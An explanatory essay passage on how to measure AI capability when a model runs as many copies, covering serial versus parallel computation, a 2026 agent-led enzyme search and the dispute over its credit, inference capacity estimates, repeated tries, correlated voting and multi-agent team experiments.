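The order of steps also matters, because some have to wait for earlier ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many squares independently, so extra processors help. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so the player has to work through a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may need as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but only a faster processor or a better method will speed up the hard one. Liu and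 colleagues therefore object to reporting total computation as a single number.

The argument relies on the widely held belief that some problems have no efficient parallel solution. It also concerns the worst cases, so a parallel shortcut may work for most of the puzzles people encounter. A tester can still report the longest chain of steps a system used without proving that no shorter one exists.

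The table gives an example of such a report for two hypothetical models, each with 100 billion weights, that solve the same problem. A model performs roughly two operations per weight to write a token, and it has to finish each token before starting the next.

| | Model A, standard | Model A, fast | Model B, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written, in sequence | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Operations | 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^14 |
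| Tokens per second | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Wall-clock time | 500 seconds | 200 seconds | 100 seconds |

Paying for fast mode reduces the time Model A takes but not the number of steps. Model B writes more slowly than the fast version of Model A but still finishes first because its solution is shorter. If the task also involves waiting for experiments or people, the tester should list that time separately.

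Some definitions of superintelligence include speed. DeepMind's 2026 threshold requires an AI to finish about ten times faster than a large group of experts but doesn't specify the hardware. The same weights could therefore meet the threshold on one machine but not on a slower one.

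## One mind run as many copies

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. An agent is an instance of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. All the agents ran on the same weights, those of Claude Mythos 5. The search tested the model, the number of agents and how they were organised together, so the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

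### The search for new enzymes

The agents were looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's biologists gave Claude one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours they used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

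One report described an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Conventional search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses any others. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that cells make a set of short RNAs from the repeats. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

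Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work contained essentially the same finding and that he had shared it with Claude. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thought Claude might have learned about his work in training, but found it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

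NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' transcripts. Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself, so its claim concerns the repeats.

SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* ("Claude went through billions of genetic records and found something in viruses") reports that Anthropic ran the whole search ten more times. The brief mentioned partner genes beside the enzymes but not repeats. The agents nearly always found the same group of enzymes, but they never loaded the DNA next to the genes, so they missed the repeats. When testers gave the most capable models that DNA, the models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts.

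The reruns are some evidence against both of Mestre's explanations. If the brief had steered the agents towards the repeats, or if the model had learned about them in training, the agents would probably have found them again in some of the reruns. But people chose the enzyme family, designed the system of workers and reviewers, decided which reports to follow up and did the experiments.

The original success was also partly luck. After ten failures in ten reruns, a tester can be 95% confident that this kind of search would find the repeats less than about 26% of the time.

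### How many minds took part

Probably far fewer than 950 agents were working at any moment. The agents used 215.6 million tokens in 77,400 seconds, an average of about 2,800 per second. If an instance writes 100 tokens per second, 28 instances writing without a break could have produced them all. More than 28 may have been open at once, because agents spend part of their time waiting for other software.

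The head count also depends on the unit.

| Unit | What it includes | Number in the enzyme search |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the trained model | 1 |
| Instance | a running copy with its own working memory | 949 in total, perhaps a few dozen at a time |
| Conversation | an exchange with a user, however many instances work on the reply | arguably 1: a brief and the reports that came back |
| Whole system | the instances, the software that connects them and the people who direct them | 1 |

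Counting the machines that run a model would give a different number from counting its conversations. A group of chips can hold one copy of the weights and use it for many conversations at once. A conversation can also stop and resume a week later on different chips.

Philosophers face the same difficulty. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks whether a user is talking to the model, to the hardware that runs it or to something that lasts only as long as the conversation. Much of this work is about consciousness and moral status, where the number of minds could matter a great deal. Bostrom argued in 2006 that running the same conscious mind twice would produce twice as much experience. But a second copy adds nothing to the pair's combined capability if it writes exactly the same answer as the first.

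Someone who only wants to measure capability can therefore leave the philosophical question open and test whichever unit the claim is about. To check a claim about how well Claude Mythos 5 reads DNA, they should test single instances. A company that wants to buy an automated research department should test the whole system, including any experts it needs.

### Population as a budget decision

An operator can change the number of instances without changing the model. Suppose a fleet of chips produces a million tokens per second when running 10,000 instances at 100 tokens per second each. If the chips were equally efficient at higher speeds, they could instead run 1,000 instances at 1,000 tokens per second each. Total output would be the same with a tenth as many instances.

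In practice, the faster instances would produce less in total. Before a chip can calculate the next token, it has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. If 100 instances are waiting for their next token, the chip can read the weights once and use them for all 100. With fewer instances, each reading produces fewer tokens.

Prices give a rough idea of how much efficiency is lost by running instances faster. At Claude Opus 4.8's prices, a budget that pays for 10,000 instances at standard speed would pay for 2,000 in fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. With no loss of efficiency, it would pay for 4,000.

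Running many slow instances has a drawback too, because each one needs memory for the text it is working on. An agent that has read several long documents uses much more memory than one that has just started, so the same chips can run fewer such agents.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for Epoch AI how many agents the world's AI chips could run. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("The combined power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year") gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The estimate assumes that an agent already has 262,000 tokens in memory and processes about 1,000 more for each request. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suit this kind of work, supplied about 73% of the capacity but only 50% of the raw computing power.

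In one check, with the model Kimi K3, a Blackwell chip produced about half the output that Epoch AI's method predicted. If the method overstated every chip equally, the estimated growth rate would still be right, but the actual number of agents would be about half the estimate. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the next generation of chips will bring a smaller improvement.

Forecasts of the number of agents depend heavily on the choice of model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, to estimate how many chips could be made. They conclude that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper, less capable ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound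 at nearly 2 billion.

### What another try adds

The simplest use of copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any correct answer. If each try independently succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

But a model can also average 5% if it has a 10% chance per try of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. Extra tries then help only with the first half.

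| Number of tries | Problems solved if every problem has a 5% chance | Problems solved if half have a 10% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

Running each problem once wouldn't distinguish these two models, but with 100 copies, one would solve nearly all the problems and the other only half.

Real models are in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a DeepSeek coding model up to 250 tries at each of a set of real software bugs and checked the repairs with automatic tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try and 56% with 250. The best single-try score by any system at the time was 43%, which means that many copies of a weaker model beat one copy of a stronger one. But if each try had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug, 27 tries would be enough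 to fix 99% of them. Many of the bugs were evidently far harder for this model than the average suggested.

The enzyme search shows that many copies can all miss the same thing. If the ten reruns were about as large as the original, roughly 9,500 sessions ran without any agent loading the right stretch of DNA. Most of those sessions had other tasks, so they weren't 9,500 attempts at the same problem. Still, a sentence in the brief telling the agents to read the DNA beside each enzyme would probably have helped more than thousands of extra sessions. It therefore matters how much people guided the original search, since a little expert advice can help more than a very large number of copies.

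### A thousand votes worth five

Extra tries are less useful if nobody can tell which answer is right. The usual substitute for checking is a vote, in which the system gives the answer that most copies chose. Voting works well if the copies make different mistakes, but copies of one model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the copies always fail together. If every pair of copies has the same correlation, n votes are worth about

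n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. For 1,000 votes with a correlation of 0.2, this is

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2) ≈ 5

The first 100 votes are already worth 4.8, so the other 900 add almost nothing. Even a million votes would be worth only five.

Suppose each copy answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. The majority answer of 1,000 independent copies would almost always be right. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the majority would be right about 68% of the time, roughly the same as with five independent copies.

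Brown and colleagues found a similar limit with mathematics problems. When they sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models, more than 95% of the problems had at least one right answer. But the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common answer, stopped improving after a few hundred answers.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* reports that when forty new instances of one Claude model each had to name a number from 1 to 100, all forty said 37. Other instances had to pick a number that few of the others would choose. Many looked for a source of randomness but found the same session identifier, and 18 out of 40 chose 60. When each instance had a private identifier, their choices were about as varied as dice rolls.

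This experiment shows that instances of one model can behave almost identically unless something makes their situations different. Because "pick a number" has no right answer, it doesn't show how often copies make the same mistakes on real problems. A private identifier is enough to make copies pick different random numbers, but it wouldn't give any copy a fact or method that the others lacked. A developer who wants copies to make different errors may have to give them different documents, tools or training.

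### Teams that did better and worse than one agent

Copies can also divide a job and exchange results. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes a team in which a lead agent plans a search and assigns parts of it to several others. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, the team scored 90% higher than a single agent running the lead agent's model. But teams typically used almost four times as many tokens as single agents, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra computation rather than the teamwork.

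*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents given comparable token budgets, across 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent.

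The difference makes sense because the financial task is easier to divide. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and the coordinator can combine their findings. In the Minecraft task, the player has to make objects in a certain order, and each step changes which materials are left. Agents working together have to keep telling one another what has changed, which uses tokens they could have spent on planning. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to add little, or do harm, when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

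A team can also be too large for its task. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?") describes an experiment by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the group had to identify the country. The agents exchanged guesses until at least 85% had agreed for three rounds in a row or they ran out of steps. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses.

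Sixteen is the best number only for this game and these agents. In the enzyme search, 949 sessions were useful because the database was huge and most of the agents didn't need to agree on anything.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam concludes from the experiments so far that the main benefit of extra agents is solving many problems sooner. The gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, so he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He concedes that the data are limited. He extrapolates from results with around 100 agents to a billion, so his conclusion is much better supported for groups of the size people use now than for the larger ones they may use later.

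Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about what many copies could achieve. They imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running far faster than today's, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. But they consider it an open question how much identical models can gain from working together. Human organisations benefit from dividing up work and from having members who know different things. AI teams today benefit mainly from dividing up work, because their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions.

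These views partly agree. A billion human-level workers could do an enormous amount of work that people already know how to divide, even if they were no better than one worker at finding an idea everyone else had missed. Whether to call them a superintelligence depends on how much of the work the definition covers can be divided among them.

### What copies can do that people can't

A company can hire more people, but it can't duplicate the ones it has. If a new engineer needs four weeks to learn how a large program works, training 500 engineers takes 2,000 person-weeks. An AI agent might also need a long time to study the program, but its operator could then copy it 500 times, including everything in its working memory. The copies could start work immediately, and the operator would pay for the study only once.

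Operators can also pause a copy while it waits for an experiment, save it as a backup or delete it when the job ends. They can run 10,000 copies for an afternoon without having to keep them running for the rest of the year.

Shared learning could matter even more. When one person learns from a mistake, colleagues have to hear about it and understand it to benefit. Instances with the same weights can, in principle, pool the adjustments that training would make to each, so that they all learn from what any one of them did. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of another agent's experience isn't always enough to learn from. An agent that watches another press a button and sees a light come on may not be able to tell whether the button caused it.

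Copies that share all their memories are more likely to make the same mistakes. If the agent misunderstood part of the program during its four weeks of study, all 500 copies start with that misunderstanding. At least one of 500 engineers who learned the program separately would probably notice the error.

Copying also makes some tests fairer than they could be with people. The students who competed with the chimpanzee Ayumu couldn't forget what they had practised and start again. A tester can save an AI agent's state before a task, then run one copy alone and teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies from that same saved state. Any consistent difference in their results must come from the number of copies, how they work together or how much computation they use.

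A score is incomplete unless the report also states how many copies of the model ran, how many tokens they used together, whether they could communicate and how the system chose its final answer. Suppose two companies each report that their model solves 80% of a set of problems. One ran a single copy per problem, while the other ran 1,000 and counted a problem as solved if any of them succeeded. The first model is far more capable per copy, and the second might be useless for problems whose answers nobody can check. Ideally, the report would also give results for several numbers of copies, to show whether adding more is likely to help.

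### A country of geniuses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Its developer can run millions of instances, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can act separately or together.

This is more specific than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it has a reference group and gives at least part of a resource budget, namely the number of instances and their speed. It doesn't specify how much smarter than a Nobel Prize winner the model has to be, or what the whole country has to accomplish.

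The population is the easier half to achieve. If Li and Bye are right, the hardware for tens of millions of agents is already on its way, although their estimate doesn't assume that each agent is a genius. A million instances at ten times human speed would do 10 million person-years of work in a calendar year. In about a week, they would match the 200,000 person-years of work by the 20,000-member group in DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence.

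Copies that match the group's hours may not match its results. Twenty thousand experts have had different teachers and careers, and they disagree about which approaches are promising, while a million copies of one genius might all favour the same approach. In the essay, Amodei allows for groups of copies with extra training for particular tasks, which would make the copies more varied. Nobody has shown how much variety this would add, or how much a research project needs.

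The two halves of the description call for different tests. A tester should check whether the model is a genius by running one instance on problems from many fields, with a fixed budget and no help from other copies. Current models would give mixed results. Claude helped a mathematician find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Testing whether the copies amount to a country would require giving the whole system a project that normally takes a large organisation, then repeating it with a tenth as many copies. If the smaller group did just as well, the other 90% of the copies contributed nothing to that project.
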